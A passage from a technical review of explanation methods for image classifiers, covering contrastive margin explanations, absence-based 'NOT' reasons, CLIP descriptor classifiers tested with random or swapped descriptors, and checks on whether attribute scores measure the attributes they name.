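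Removing the class names and pooling the descriptors into one list lets a descriptor classifier use the same formula. Each descriptor then has a weight of 1/|D(c)| for every class c that lists it and zero for the rest. If "cash register" is one of six descriptors for a shoe store and one of five for a barber shop, its weight in the margin is 1/6 − 1/5 = −1/30. A cash register would count slightly in favour of the barber shop, only because the barber shop's list is shorter. Removing the names would also make the classifier much less accurate, so this is more useful for understanding the problem than for fixing it.

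### Testing margin explanations on an ordinary network

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, apply the margin to a network that has no attribute layer. They argue that people usually want to know "why P rather than Q?", above all when the model has made a mistake, often confuses two classes, or chooses between them by a narrow margin. Their method has three steps:

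1. Take the internal activations of an ImageNet network for pictures of one class, and factor them into ten patterns, such that a sum of the patterns in non-negative amounts roughly reproduces each activation.
2. Find how much of each pattern a new photograph contains.
3. Divide the margin among the patterns with Integrated Gradients, which multiplies each amount by the average slope of the margin as all the amounts rise from zero to their actual values.

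If only linear steps follow the layer, the slope is constant and the result is again a difference in weights times a score. The patterns have no names, so a user has to guess what each one is from example crops.

Visser and colleagues' main example is beagle against English foxhound, two breeds that the network often confuses. Pattern 9 is important for recognising beagles in general but matters much less for this pair. Pattern 2 comes from pictures of beagles but counts strongly in favour of foxhound. A list of what matters for "beagle" would have presented it as evidence for beagle. Visser and colleagues also split each contribution into its effects on the two class scores. Several patterns raised both scores, so their effects largely cancelled, presumably because these patterns reflect features that all hounds share. More of the same patterns clearly favoured beagle when the alternative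 was Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagle less often.

They tested the rankings by deleting patterns. To delete a pattern, they subtracted the activation's component along the pattern's direction, then measured how far the margin moved. Across 202 pairs of classes, deleting the two patterns ranked highest for the margin moved it further in the predicted direction than deleting two random patterns or the two that matter most for the class in general. The advantage over the general ranking was clearest for patterns that favour the foil. This is decent evidence that the signs and order of the scores reflect how the patterns affect the network's behaviour. They are more cautious about the sizes of the scores, because the ten patterns reproduce the activations only approximately.

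Visser and colleagues also tested whether the top two patterns for a pair of classes were specific to that pair. They deleted the patterns and compared the change in the pair's margin with the change in a broader contrast, such as dogs against everything else. For beagle and foxhound, the deletion also affected the network's evidence for "dog" in general. The effect was more specific when the foil was further from the target in ImageNet's hierarchy of categories, and sweeps for 12 target classes showed the same tendency. So even a margin explanation may consist largely of shared features for the closest pairs, where users are most likely to ask about a rejection.

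The method also can't identify the absence of a pattern as a reason. The amounts are never negative and the baseline is zero, so a pattern that the photograph lacks contributes nothing. In these experiments the patterns came only from pictures of the chosen class, so they don't include features that only foxhounds have. The charts therefore can't show that "it isn't a foxhound because it lacks X", although the red bars for albatross are supposed to show this kind of explanation.

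### Reasons that begin with "NOT"

Attribute classifiers with normalised scores give absences as reasons, like "NOT tusks" for the zebra. Srivastava and colleagues found that absences made up 23.10% of the top-five reasons on CUB for the label-free model (6,687 of 28,950) and 0.56% for VLG-CBM (162 of 28,950). With five reasons per image, this averages slightly more than one "NOT" per explanation from the label-free model and about one in every 36 explanations from VLG-CBM.

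They consider such reasons less informative, and one of their examples supports them. The label-free model gives these five reasons for one bird:

| Reason | Contribution |
|---|---|
| NOT a brown and white color scheme | 1.77 |
| NOT white and black coloration | 1.66 |
| iridescent feathers | 1.37 |
| NOT a black bib with white stripes | 1.29 |
| NOT a black and white color scheme | 1.01 |

The list includes two colour schemes that the bird doesn't have, one of them twice in different words, but not the bird's actual colour. Many species would fit the list. Limiting the model to an average of five weights per class didn't help in this case, because four of the five reasons still began with "NOT", and the largest of them grew to 2.39.

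The large difference between the models may come more from how their scores are distributed than from how they recognise birds. Suppose an attribute appears in 2% of the training images, and its score is 1 when present and 0 when absent. The mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation 0.14, so after normalisation its presence scores 7.0 and its absence only −0.14, which could hardly ever reach the top five. VLG-CBM is trained on yes-or-no labels, which should push its scores towards this distribution. The label-free model is trained to match CLIP similarities, which vary more smoothly, so many images can score well below the average.

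The count also ignores how much each reason contributes to the class score. VLG-CBM's explanation for the bobolink includes "NOT white stripes above the eyes", which contributes 0.01 to a class score of 6.62. That reason adds one to the total of 162, the same as a "NOT" that contributed a quarter of the class score.

For another bird, the label-free model's second reason, after "a yellow head", is "NOT a red crest on the head". The missing crest is about the best reason available for why the bird isn't a cardinal, but it is useless if the foil is another yellow bird without a crest. An explanation of a single class score doesn't include a foil, so the reader can't tell which species the missing crest is supposed to rule out. Many "NOT" reasons seem to have this problem because the chart omits the comparison, which a margin chart would supply.

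### Absences that matter to the decision

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, argue that the absence of a feature can be a reason for a classification. People describe Steve as the tall man with long hair who doesn't wear glasses, because Bob is also tall and long-haired but wears them. A doctor who finds a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills, will most likely diagnose flu rather than pneumonia. The first three symptoms fit both illnesses, so the diagnosis depends on the absence of the other two. Doctors call such absent symptoms pertinent negatives. Dhurandhar and colleagues define a pertinent negative as a factor whose absence is necessary for the classification, and they look for the smallest set that separates the case from the closest other class.

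Their method searches for the smallest addition to the input that changes the answer. For an image x and an addition δ, it minimises

c · f(x, δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

The function f falls as the highest-scoring rival class overtakes the original one, and stops falling once the rival leads by a set amount. The next two terms keep the addition small and confined to a few pixels. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce realistic images, so the last term penalises additions that make the picture look unnatural. The constants c, β and γ set the relative weights of the terms. For a handwritten 3, the search finds a short horizontal line at the top, which would turn the digit into a 5. The explanation is that the image is a 3 partly because that line isn't there.

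Dhurandhar and colleagues distinguish pertinent negatives from the "negatively relevant" features that other methods highlight, which are present in the image and count against the chosen class. The absence of the line, by contrast, supports the chosen class. A "NOT" bar with a positive contribution resembles a pertinent negative in this respect, but it hasn't passed the same test. It shows only that a low attribute score raised the class score, and the classifier might have given the same answer if the attribute score had been high.

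With a linear class layer, the user can do this test by hand. Zebra leads elephant by 5.0, and each point added to the tusk score reduces that lead by 1.8, the difference between the two weights. To eliminate the lead, the tusk score would have to rise by 5.0 / 1.8, or about 2.8, from −1.5 to 1.3. If photographs with clearly visible tusks score around 2.5, that score would change the answer to "elephant", so the missing tusks are a necessary part of the decision. No tusk score would make any difference to the choice between "zebra" and "horse". However, this calculation changes the score without changing the picture.

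"Absent" is harder to define for a photograph than for a handwritten digit, where an empty pixel is black. For colour images, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating the most typical pixel value as no signal and any change from it as an addition. That definition would be odd for a white bird against a dark sea. Attribute scores avoid this difficulty, but only if each score measures the attribute it is named after.

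An explanation can have the right form without any such test. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) produces statements that an image is a teapot instead of a vase because it contains some concepts "and does not contain" others. The program takes a correctly classified teapot, finds the vase photograph with the most similar internal vector, lists the internal units relevant to each decision, and removes those on both lists. The units left on the vase's list become what the teapot "does not contain". The program never checks whether adding any of these would change the classification, so if the vase happened to stand in front of a curtain, the missing curtain could become a reason for "teapot".

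These explanations are also long, and giving their units readable names is optional. The median length was about 17 units even when the program used only the most relevant ones (those that account for the top quarter of total relevance), and about 100 for the least relevant quarter. Rotating the picture by 180 degrees hardly changed the lengths, except among the least relevant units. Random noise changed them at every relevance level, but the paper reports in one passage that the explanations got shorter and in another that they got longer.

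### Minimal sets of attributes

A decision may depend on several attributes together, so that removing any one of them leaves it unchanged. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) search for sets of attributes. They call a set a contrastive explanation if erasing it changes the predicted class and erasing any smaller part of it doesn't. They also look for minimal sets that preserve the prediction when all other attributes are erased.

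Canizales and colleagues explain networks that don't score attributes themselves, so they fit a linear map from each network's internal space to CLIP's and another one back. An attribute's strength is the cosine between the mapped image vector and CLIP's vector for the attribute's text, after centring both. To erase an attribute, they change the image vector so that this cosine becomes zero and the other strengths change as little as possible. Then they map the vector back and run the rest of the network to get a classification.

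Because strengths can be negative, "NOT" reasons can be tested too. One set for pictures of ships contains a positive "bay" and a negative "countryside". Erasing both sets their strengths to zero, and the network then stops classifying the picture as a ship. So the network chooses "ship" partly because the picture seems unlike countryside.

Setting an attribute's score to neutral, the average of zero, is a different change from adding the attribute. If the zebra classifier's stripe score drops to neutral, "horse" wins by 0.2, so stripes form a minimal set on their own. If the tusk score rises to neutral, "zebra" still leads "elephant" by 2.3, so missing tusks aren't a reason by themselves. But their absence was necessary in the test that gave the picture clear tusks. A user who reads that an absence "matters" needs to know which of the two changes the test made.

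With 300 attributes there are 2^300 possible sets, and a strict check of even one explanation means trying every combination of the remaining attributes. Canizales and colleagues reduce the check to one run of the network by assuming that restoring an erased attribute never moves the answer away from the original class. They report evidence that this holds for their networks. In a linear classifier, however, the assumption can fail for any attribute that favours the foil, since restoring that attribute could change a close decision to the foil. Some of the sets may therefore be less sufficient than the one-run check suggests.

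For a group of images, such as correctly classified deer, ten or fewer explanations usually covered every image, and sets of one or two attributes covered more images than larger sets. But a single image could have many sets. For cars, one of the search procedures found an average of about 1,600 contrastive sets per image with one method of erasing attributes, 167 with another and 56 with a third, though all three methods are meant to remove the same attributes. Time limits on the search may explain part of the difference, but it is hard to call any one set *the* reason for a decision when the number of sets depends so heavily on the erasure method.

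Some of the sets make little sense. "Fairy" and "coal" were each among the five most widely applicable explanations for satellite images of annual crops. Canizales and colleagues treat irrelevant attributes as signs that a network relies on accidental regularities, although they suggest that the quality of the linear maps might explain why one type of network had more of them. It seems reasonable to suspect the map in the case of "fairy" too. If erasing a direction changes the answer, the direction matters, but its name comes from a text vector in a different model and may not fit. Any change of class also counts for their contrastive sets, so explaining why a particular class was rejected would require keeping only the sets that lead to that class.

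### Absences written into the text

So far, the word "NOT" has come from the sign of a number and was not in the text given to CLIP. A descriptor can also contain the negation itself, as in "a head without a crest", but CLIP-type models handle such texts badly. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 79,000 examples from images, videos and medical data. The models had to find pictures that contain one thing but not another, or pick the right caption from several with negations, and they often did no better than chance.

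The problem appears to lie in the model's text encoder. According to *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP and larger models of its type typically give "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass" nearly the same vector, so no photograph can be much closer to one than to the other. The descriptor "without a crest" would then score highest for birds with crests. The likely cause is the training data, since captions seldom mention what a picture doesn't show. According to *Not Just What's There* (2026), at most 0.7% of captions contain a negation.

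Further training helps somewhat. Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on millions of artificial captions with negations, which improved recall on negated searches by 10% and accuracy on the multiple-choice questions by 28%. *Know "No" Better* (2025) takes a similar approach with captions from language models. *Not Just What's There* warns that fine-tuning overwrites what CLIP has learned and may work poorly on new kinds of images, so it adds a separate module for negation instead.

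Scores on these benchmarks need careful interpretation. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) describes two of them. CC-Neg tests whether a model prefers a correct caption to one that denies something visible in the picture. NegRefCOCOg, from *Know "No" Better*, tests whether a model can pick the picture that lacks a named object, action or attribute, which is much closer to the claim in a rejection chart. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* adds that improvements on retrieval tests reflect both real understanding of negation and ordinary matching. For example, a model might find "a lawn without a dog" just by getting better at recognising lawns.

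One way to check a list of descriptors for this problem is to search for "no", "not" and "without", then score each matching descriptor again with the negation removed. If the two versions score about the same on pictures with and without the attribute, the bar doesn't show that the attribute is absent. This check would miss less obvious cases. For example, the lemur list that Menon and Vondrick give GPT-3 as a model answer includes a "wet and hairless nose", and the check wouldn't test whether CLIP's score for "hairless" reflects a lack of hair.

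## Swapping the descriptors and removing the class name

Each text that a descriptor classifier compares with a photograph contains a class name and a descriptor, and the similarity might come almost entirely from the name. A user can find out by changing one half of the texts at a time and running the classifier again on labelled photographs:

1. Classify the photographs with the class names alone, in the same sentence pattern as the descriptor texts.
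2. Classify them with the original descriptors.
3. Keep the names and randomise the descriptors, for example by giving each class another class's list.
4. Keep the descriptors and remove the names, or replace them with names that the model has rarely seen.
5. Compare the accuracies, and count the photographs that got a different label.

If the classifier relies on the attributes, it should be much less accurate with random descriptors but still fairly accurate without the class names. If it relies on the names, the opposite should be true.

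### Class names with random descriptors

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, ran the first half of this test on eight benchmarks with ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP models. Their name-only prompt was "A photo of a waffle", and they added descriptors after it, as in "A photo of a waffle, which has a round shape". They replaced GPT-3's descriptors in several ways. For a shared set, they gave every class the same few descriptors, drawn at random from the whole data set. For nonsense, they used 30 strings of random words or characters, such as "foot loud" or "jmhj, !J#m". For swapped lists, they gave each class the complete list of another class.

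| Accuracy (%) | Name alone | GPT-3 descriptors | Shared random set | Nonsense | Swapped lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.01 | 63.12 | 62.89 | 63.31 | 59.62 |
| CUB (birds) | 51.28 | 52.47 | 52.64 | 52.38 | 52.52 |
| Oxford Pets | 85.06 | 86.54 | 87.04 | 85.70 | 86.28 |
| DTD (textures) | 43.18 | 43.99 | 43.35 | 43.16 | 38.42 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 40.78 | 43.29 | 39.74 | 44.31 | 33.63 |
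| **Average of all eight** | **57.34** | **58.56** | **58.16** | **58.57** | **55.03** |

On average, GPT-3's descriptors raise accuracy by 1.22 points over the names alone, and nonsense raises it by 1.23. The shared set adds 0.82, although it gives the classifier no attribute that belongs to one class more than another. Results are similar with a larger CLIP model, which averages 67.34% with names, 69.14% with descriptors and 68.95% with nonsense. With a third model, nonsense produces about three quarters of the gain from descriptors.

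Swapping the descriptor lists between classes lowers average accuracy to 55.03%, which is worse than using no descriptors, so the classifier doesn't simply ignore the words after the class name. Roth and colleagues point out that a descriptor often contains keywords for its own class, which pull the text towards the wrong answer when the descriptor is given to another class. Swapping does a lot of harm for textures and satellite images, hardly any for pets, and none for birds. A chart for a CUB photograph could therefore list the attributes of another bird species, and the classifier would be right just as often.

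### Prompt averaging as the rival explanation

Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to prompt averaging. CLIP's response to a class depends partly on accidents of wording, and the average over many wordings smooths these out. A simplified model shows how this could work. For one photograph, split the similarity to the text for class c and descriptor d into three parts:

s(c, d) = n_c + e_d + r_cd

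Here n_c comes from the class name, e_d is how well the descriptor fits the photograph whatever the class, and r_cd is what remains because CLIP happens to respond oddly to that combination of words. If classes p and q share the same m descriptors, the margin between them is

margin(p, q) = (n_p − n_q) + (1/m) · Σ (r_pd − r_qd), summed over the shared descriptors

The e_d terms cancel, which removes any evidence that the photograph shows one attribute more clearly than another. Averaging over texts still helps, because it reduces the random effects of wording. Suppose the class names give the right class a margin of 0.010, and the wording of a single text typically shifts that margin by 0.015 in either direction. One text would then often give the wrong answer. With 30 texts, the typical shift falls to 0.015 / √30, or about 0.003, provided the shifts are independent of each other.

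This model also explains why average accuracy fell to 56.82%, below that of the names alone, when Roth and colleagues drew a separate random set of real descriptors for each class. The e_d terms no longer cancel, so they add noise to the comparison. With five times as many descriptors per class, the noise should average out, and accuracy did recover to 58.02%. Anyone who repeats the test should report whether the classes shared their random descriptors, because that choice alone can determine whether randomising appears to reduce accuracy.

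Averaging may not fully explain why nonsense helps, however. Nonsense beat the class names alone even with only two strings per class, which leaves little to average, so the phrase "which has" may also help. Roth and colleagues also tried 30 sensible prompts written by people, such as "A tattoo of a" followed by the class name. Over eleven benchmarks, these reached 55.58%, compared with 55.01% for the plain prompt and 56.31% for nonsense. It isn't clear why nonsense did better than the sensible prompts.

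Roth and colleagues also scored each class by its best-matching descriptor instead of the mean. They reasoned that if the meaning of the descriptors helped, picking the most suitable one should help too. Accuracy over the eleven benchmarks fell from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below plain CLIP. This is weaker evidence than the result with random descriptors, because a classifier that did recognise attributes would probably also get worse if it had to judge a bird by one attribute instead of seven. A class with a long list of descriptors also has more chances of a lucky match.

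The averaging effect also appears in SigLIP 2, a newer model that also compares images with texts. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) reports that two ways of averaging prompts beat every prompt used alone. This supports the rival explanation, but the comparison doesn't test descriptors.

### How much gain there is to explain

With the same CLIP model, Menon and Vondrick gained 4.5 points on ImageNet by using descriptors, but Roth and colleagues found a gain of only 1.1. The main difference is the baseline. Menon and Vondrick compared their descriptor texts with the bare class name, whereas Roth and colleagues put "A photo of a" before the name in both conditions. Without descriptors, adding these four words to the bare name raises accuracy from 58.46% to 62.01%, so they seem to account for about 3.5 of the original 4.5 points.

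Menon and Vondrick said they left out the 80 prompts that OpenAI wrote by hand for ImageNet because those took a lot of manual work. Still, a reader who saw only the 4.5-point gain could easily conclude that CLIP had started to use beaks and stripes. A fair baseline uses the same wording as the descriptor texts except for the descriptor, and ideally the same number of texts per class.

### Descriptors without the class name

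In *PEEB*, Pham, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran both halves of the test on CUB. They replaced each descriptor with one from another class chosen at random.

| Accuracy on CUB (%) | Correct descriptors | Descriptors from other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Menon and Vondrick's classifier, with names | 53.78 | 52.88 |
| The same classifier, without names | 5.89 | 0.59 |
| PEEB, which never uses names | 64.33 | 0.88 |

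Using wrong descriptors lowered the accuracy of Menon and Vondrick's classifier by 0.9 points, and removing the class names lowered it by almost 48. This comparison alone suggests that nearly all of the accuracy comes from the names. But the correct descriptors do carry some information about the species, since without the names (second row) they give 5.89% accuracy, compared with 0.5% for guessing among 200 species. Exchanging the descriptors destroys this information, but the information makes little difference once the name is in the text.

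Removing the name also changes the kind of text CLIP processes, leaving only fragments such as "long tail". Pham and colleagues therefore also replaced the common names with scientific ones, such as *Passerina ciris* for the painted bunting. The text is still a complete phrase about a bird, but it uses a name that was rare in CLIP's training data.

Their paper gives two figures for the accuracy of Menon and Vondrick's classifier with scientific names. The introduction says it falls to 5.95%, but the results table and discussion give 7.66%. The introduction probably copied the wrong number, since the table lists 5.95% as the accuracy of plain CLIP. Either figure supports much the same conclusion. On two larger bird collections, accuracy with descriptors fell from 41.01% to 6.27% and from 17.57% to 2.87%.

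The descriptors raise plain CLIP's accuracy from 5.95% by 1.7 points with scientific names, and from 52.02% by 1.8 points with common names. Menon and Vondrick, however, found that descriptors mattered more for obscure names in a small test with things that became famous after CLIP's training. For the game Wordle and the *Ever Given*, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal, their descriptors retrieved every added photograph, whereas CLIP with the name alone found none of the Wordle pictures and 10% of the ship pictures. The paper mentions five added photographs per category, though a recall of 10% needs at least ten. The two results may not conflict, because a container ship blocking a canal is much easier to describe than one bunting among many.

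### Two reasons for a low score without names

A classifier can fail without class names because CLIP can't recognise the attributes or because the descriptors don't single out the class. If GPT-3 lists "brown streaked feathers" for ten kinds of sparrow, even a perfect detector of those feathers couldn't tell the sparrows apart. The drop to 5.89% could come from either problem or both.

In *Enhancing Visual Classification using Comparative Descriptors*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024) kept ViT-B/32 but changed the descriptors. For each class, they found the classes with the closest names in CLIP's embedding space, then asked GPT-4o, a later language model, which features distinguish the class from each of these neighbours. Without class names, accuracy on CUB was 4.45% with GPT-4o's ordinary descriptors and 18.62% with the comparative ones. The averages over 13 data sets were 23.74% and 34.67%.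 So a good part of the failure on CUB came from what the language model was asked, and CLIP can use bare descriptors better than the 5.89% suggests.

The improvement mostly disappears when the prompts include class names again. Over the same 13 data sets, accuracy was 57.55% with the plain prompt, 58.82% with nonsense, 59.05% with ordinary GPT-4o descriptors and 59.97% with comparative ones. The comparative lists are also longer, and averaging over more descriptors could help by itself. When Lee and colleagues cut both kinds of list to five random descriptors per class, the gap shrank from 0.92 to 0.35 percentage points (58.66% against 58.31%). *MADS* (2025), which uses encyclopedia articles to help classify images, also describes such methods as relying heavily on class names, even when the descriptions come from stronger language models.

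Gare and colleagues blame this on the language model having no access to the images. It describes strawberries as red, but the strawberries in ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings, have no colour, so "red" counts against the right answer. When they used labelled ImageNet photographs to choose five descriptors per class from GPT-3's pool, accuracy without class names rose from 15.5% to 19.4%. With a larger pool, taken from two attribute data sets, it reached 23.8%.

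They conclude that the selection matters and not the vocabulary, but another of their comparisons makes this doubtful. When they removed the limit of five attributes and used the same selection method on both pools, with 16 photographs per class, the larger pool reached 45.5% and GPT-3's pool only 18.1%. Their experiments are from 2026 but use a CLIP model from 2021, as do most repeats of this test. A user of a newer model would do better to run the test again than to rely on these percentages.

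### A classifier that needs its descriptors

Pham and colleagues built PEEB so that the descriptors would have to do the work. It gives each bird species 12 descriptors written by GPT-4, one for each of 12 body parts, and classifies a photograph as follows:

1. An image encoder turns the photograph into many vectors, each for a different region.
2. For each part name, such as "wings", the program picks the region vector most similar to it.
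3. A small network converts the 12 chosen vectors so that they can be compared with the descriptors.
4. The score of a class is the sum of 12 dot products, each between a part of the bird and the class's descriptor for that part.

score(c) = Σ v_i · t_ci, summed over the 12 parts i

Here v_i is the converted vector for part i, and t_ci is the text vector of class c's descriptor of that part. The descriptors contain no species names. Pham and colleagues trained the model on about 290,000 photographs of about 11,000 species, excluding CUB's test photographs.

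In one example, Menon and Vondrick's classifier labels a photograph "blue jay" with the correct descriptors and still does after the swap, while PEEB changes its answer from "blue jay" to "least tern".

PEEB's fall to near-guessing on CUB proves that its decisions depend on its descriptors, but not that the descriptors are true. During training, PEEB learns to match pictures of blue jays with whatever GPT-4 wrote about blue jays. Swapping the lists would also cause a collapse in a model that had memorised each list as a label for its species. Pham and colleagues checked the descriptors of 20 species by hand and found that on average 45% of them didn't accurately describe the bird, so PEEB can depend fully on a false reason.

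Other results suggest that PEEB does more than memorise codes. In a separate experiment, Pham and colleagues excluded every CUB species from the large training set, then trained the model on only some of them. Its accuracy was 41.7% on the species it had never seen and 80.8% on the others. They could also add a species by editing text. PEEB had mistaken an eastern bluebird for an indigo bunting, so they copied the bunting's 12 descriptors, rewrote those for the throat and wings, and added the result as a new class. PEEB then classified the bird correctly, and the match for the wings rose from 0.57 to 0.74. Correcting some of the faulty descriptors raised accuracy on the affected species by 10 points.

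PEEB always picks a region for each part, even if the part isn't visible, so a hidden tail can still add to a class score. This weakness matters when interpreting why PEEB rejected a class.

### Selecting descriptors that help

Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, reply that descriptors can help for their meaning, provided someone selects the right ones. They put the class name in only one text per class and leave it out of all the others, so that the descriptors can't help by rewording the name. If every class has the same number of descriptors, the class score is proportional to

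w · (similarity to the name text) + (mean similarity to the nameless descriptors)

The weight w sets how much the class name counts. At w = 0 only the descriptors count, and for a very large w the classifier is plain CLIP.

Their selection method works on each photograph separately:

1. Take the few classes that plain CLIP, using names alone, considers most likely.
2. Look up each descriptor's average similarity to labelled training photographs of each class.
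3. For each candidate class, keep the five descriptors whose average for that class exceeds the averages for the other candidates by the most.
4. Score the candidates again with the name text and the selected descriptors.

For example, "sailing through the air" helps separate an albatross from a penguin, while "is a seabird" applies to both. Ma and colleagues also applied the selection to a pool of random characters, which serves as a control. The table shows each method that uses descriptors at its best value of w.

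| Accuracy (%) | Name alone | GPT-3's own lists | Selected descriptors | Selected random characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 40.92 | 43.31 | 49.89 | 40.82 |
| DTD | 43.09 | 43.09 | 47.23 | 44.73 |
| CUB | 51.69 | 51.79 | 53.80 | 52.31 |
| Flowers102 | 62.81 | 62.97 | 66.37 | 66.12 |
| ImageNet | 61.87 | 61.99 | 62.57 | 62.18 |

The result for satellite images is good evidence for the reply, because selected descriptors add nine points and selected random characters add nothing. But for flowers, random characters give nearly the whole gain. Some strings happen to lie closer to one flower's photographs than to another's, and the selection finds them because it uses the class labels. (A trained model with random attributes can exploit the same chance similarities.) The gain on flowers is therefore weak evidence that the descriptors' meaning matters. The method needs no training in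 the usual sense, but it used 20 labelled photographs per class for flowers, 29 for CUB and 732 for ImageNet.

With w = 0, a set of selected descriptors reached 41.53% accuracy on CUB, compared with 3.47% for the language model's own assignments and 0.43% for random ones. These figures overstate the difference, because the selected descriptors are used only to choose among candidates that CLIP has already found using the class names. The random assignments scored about the same as guessing among all 200 species, so they were apparently not limited to such candidates. Lee and colleagues report that plain CLIP's top five include the right species for 83.5% of CUB images. A random pick from those five would be right about 17% of the time, which is a fairer baseline than 0.43%.

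Ma and colleagues also put the class names back and used the best match instead of the mean. With the selected descriptors, this beat the mean over GPT-3's own lists by 2 to 10 points on five of seven data sets. The drop that Roth and colleagues saw with the best match is therefore partly due to poor descriptors.

But a descriptor can help CLIP separate two classes without being a sensible reason. For one texture photograph, the method selected "Uniform pattern of parallel ridges" for the class "blotchy" and "Curved teardrop shapes" for "stained". For a satellite image, the descriptors of permanent crop land included a change in crops through the seasons, which no single picture can show. If a chart displayed these descriptors as reasons, they would look wrong to anyone who knows the classes, even though they had passed a test of usefulness.

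### Individual decisions behind an unchanged average

Accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change, if new errors and new successes cancel out. In Pham and colleagues' test, the classifier with names was right for 53.78% of the images before the exchange and 52.88% after it. These percentages add up to 106.66, so at least 6.66% of the images must have been right both times. The exchange could therefore have changed anywhere between 0.9% and 93.3% of the decisions. The true share is surely much nearer the lower end, but the averages don't establish that, let alone that no decision depended on a descriptor.

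Roth and colleagues counted the images that plain CLIP got wrong and the new texts got right, and the reverse. GPT-3's descriptors changed significantly more answers than nonsense did, even on food and satellite images, where nonsense was more accurate. They take this to mean that real descriptors have a structurally different effect that complements the effect of random ones. Adding GPT-3's descriptors to the nonsense raised the larger CLIP model's average accuracy from 68.95% to 69.53%. For ViT-B/32 they cite a rise from 58.57% to 60.21%, but the prompts behind the higher figure also name the general category, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle". When both conditions name the category, the rise is from 59.47% to 60.21%.

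The larger number of changed answers is hard to interpret because every class had the same nonsense strings, while GPT-3's lists differed between classes. In the simplified model above, separate lists leave the e_d terms in the margin, and these terms would change more answers whether or not they reflect what is in the picture. A better control would give each class its own list of nonsense strings.

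A user can run the test on a single photograph to judge one explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier prefers "blue jay" to "least tern" by a margin of 0.030. The user keeps both names, draws 100 random sets of descriptors, gives each set to both classes, and gets margins that average 0.028 with a standard deviation of 0.004. The names would have produced this answer without the listed attributes. For a second photograph, the original margin is 0.012, but the random sets average −0.010 with the same standard deviation. The descriptors changed this answer, and the user can replace them one at a time to find which ones mattered. If the margin disappears when "blue crest" is replaced, those words were part of the real reason, although CLIP may have matched them to a blue sky.

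## Checking that each score measures the attribute it names

A user has to compare the score for "blue crest" with what the pictures contain to find out whether the score measures the crest or the sky. The possible checks depend on what the user knows about the pictures.

| What the user has | Check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute labels for each image | Compare scores with labels, one attribute at a time | Test images may share accidental regularities with the training images |
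| Attribute labels for each class | Make the same comparison | A model can recognise the class and look up its attributes |
| The position of each part | Hide the part, then hide a different one | A picture with a black patch is unlike the training images |
| Class labels and a reliable list of each class's attributes | Classify with a fixed rule from attributes to classes | A model can recognise the class and look up its attributes |
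| Images only | Label a sample by hand | Small samples give rough answers |

### Comparing scores with attribute labels

Accuracy can be high even for attributes that a classifier can't detect. If 5% of the test photographs show a crest, a score that is always zero is right for 95% of them. Averaging over attributes can also hide failures. If the scores for 100 attributes are 99% accurate and the scores for another 12 are 80% accurate, the average is still 97%.

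The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is more informative. It is the chance that a random image with the attribute scores higher than a random image without it. The AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing, however rare the attribute is. A user should calculate it separately for each attribute in the explanation.

On CUB, where all photographs of a species share their attribute labels, even a perfect AUC is weak evidence that a score measures the attribute it names. A model could recognise the species and look up its attributes. If it named the right species for 80% of photographs, and for the other 20% picked a similar species that shares 85% of the labels, its attribute accuracy would be 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.85 = 97%. Koh and colleagues' joint model also got about 80% of species right, with an attribute error of about 3%. Their model may not work this way, but its attribute error doesn't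 rule it out.

Not every data set has this problem. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) used CUB and 36,369 knee x-rays. Each x-ray has its own attribute labels, which can differ between knees with the same arthritis grade, so a model can't reproduce them just by recognising the grade.

For birds, a comparison within one species prevents the model from inferring the attribute from the species. The user could collect 20 photographs of a species that show its white wing bars and 20 in which the bars are out of view, then calculate the AUC for "white wing bars" on all 40. A model that only recognises the species should get about 0.5. A higher value is better evidence that the score measures the wing bars, although the two groups may also differ in the bird's pose, and the score could depend on that instead. The original CUB annotations,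 made before the majority vote, could supply the labels, although they are noisy.

### Where in the image a score comes from

A saliency map marks the pixels a score is most sensitive to. Margeloiu and colleagues made these maps for attribute scores on CUB using three methods: taking the slope of the score with respect to each pixel, averaging those slopes over noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird. For "leg color", none of the methods highlighted the leg.

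These results appeared in both joint and independent models, so joint training can't be the whole cause. The species-level labels could explain the results in both, since training on them rewards a model for recognising the species.

The evidence is fairly thin. Margeloiu and colleagues printed maps for wing pattern, leg colour and bill shape, and judged them by eye without measuring how much of each map fell on the right part of the bird. They also suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottleneck models. A map that covers the whole bird is also ambiguous, because a model might need the bird's outline to find its wing.

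In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) measured how changing an image affects its attribute scores. They define an attribute's local region as the smallest set of pixels sufficient to determine it, such as the tail for "black tail". A model respects locality if changes outside this region don't change the attribute's score.

In their masking test on CUB, they blacked out the pixels within 30% of the image's width of a body part's centre, except those closer to another part. They then compared how much an attribute's score changed on average when they hid its own part and when they hid an unrelated part. They repeated the test on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, where the attributes were ten objects such as bowls and the masks covered each object's bounding box.

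| Average change in attribute score | Own region hidden | Unrelated region hidden |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, concept bottleneck model | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB, label-free model | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB, concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB, probabilistic model | 0.008 | 0.007 |
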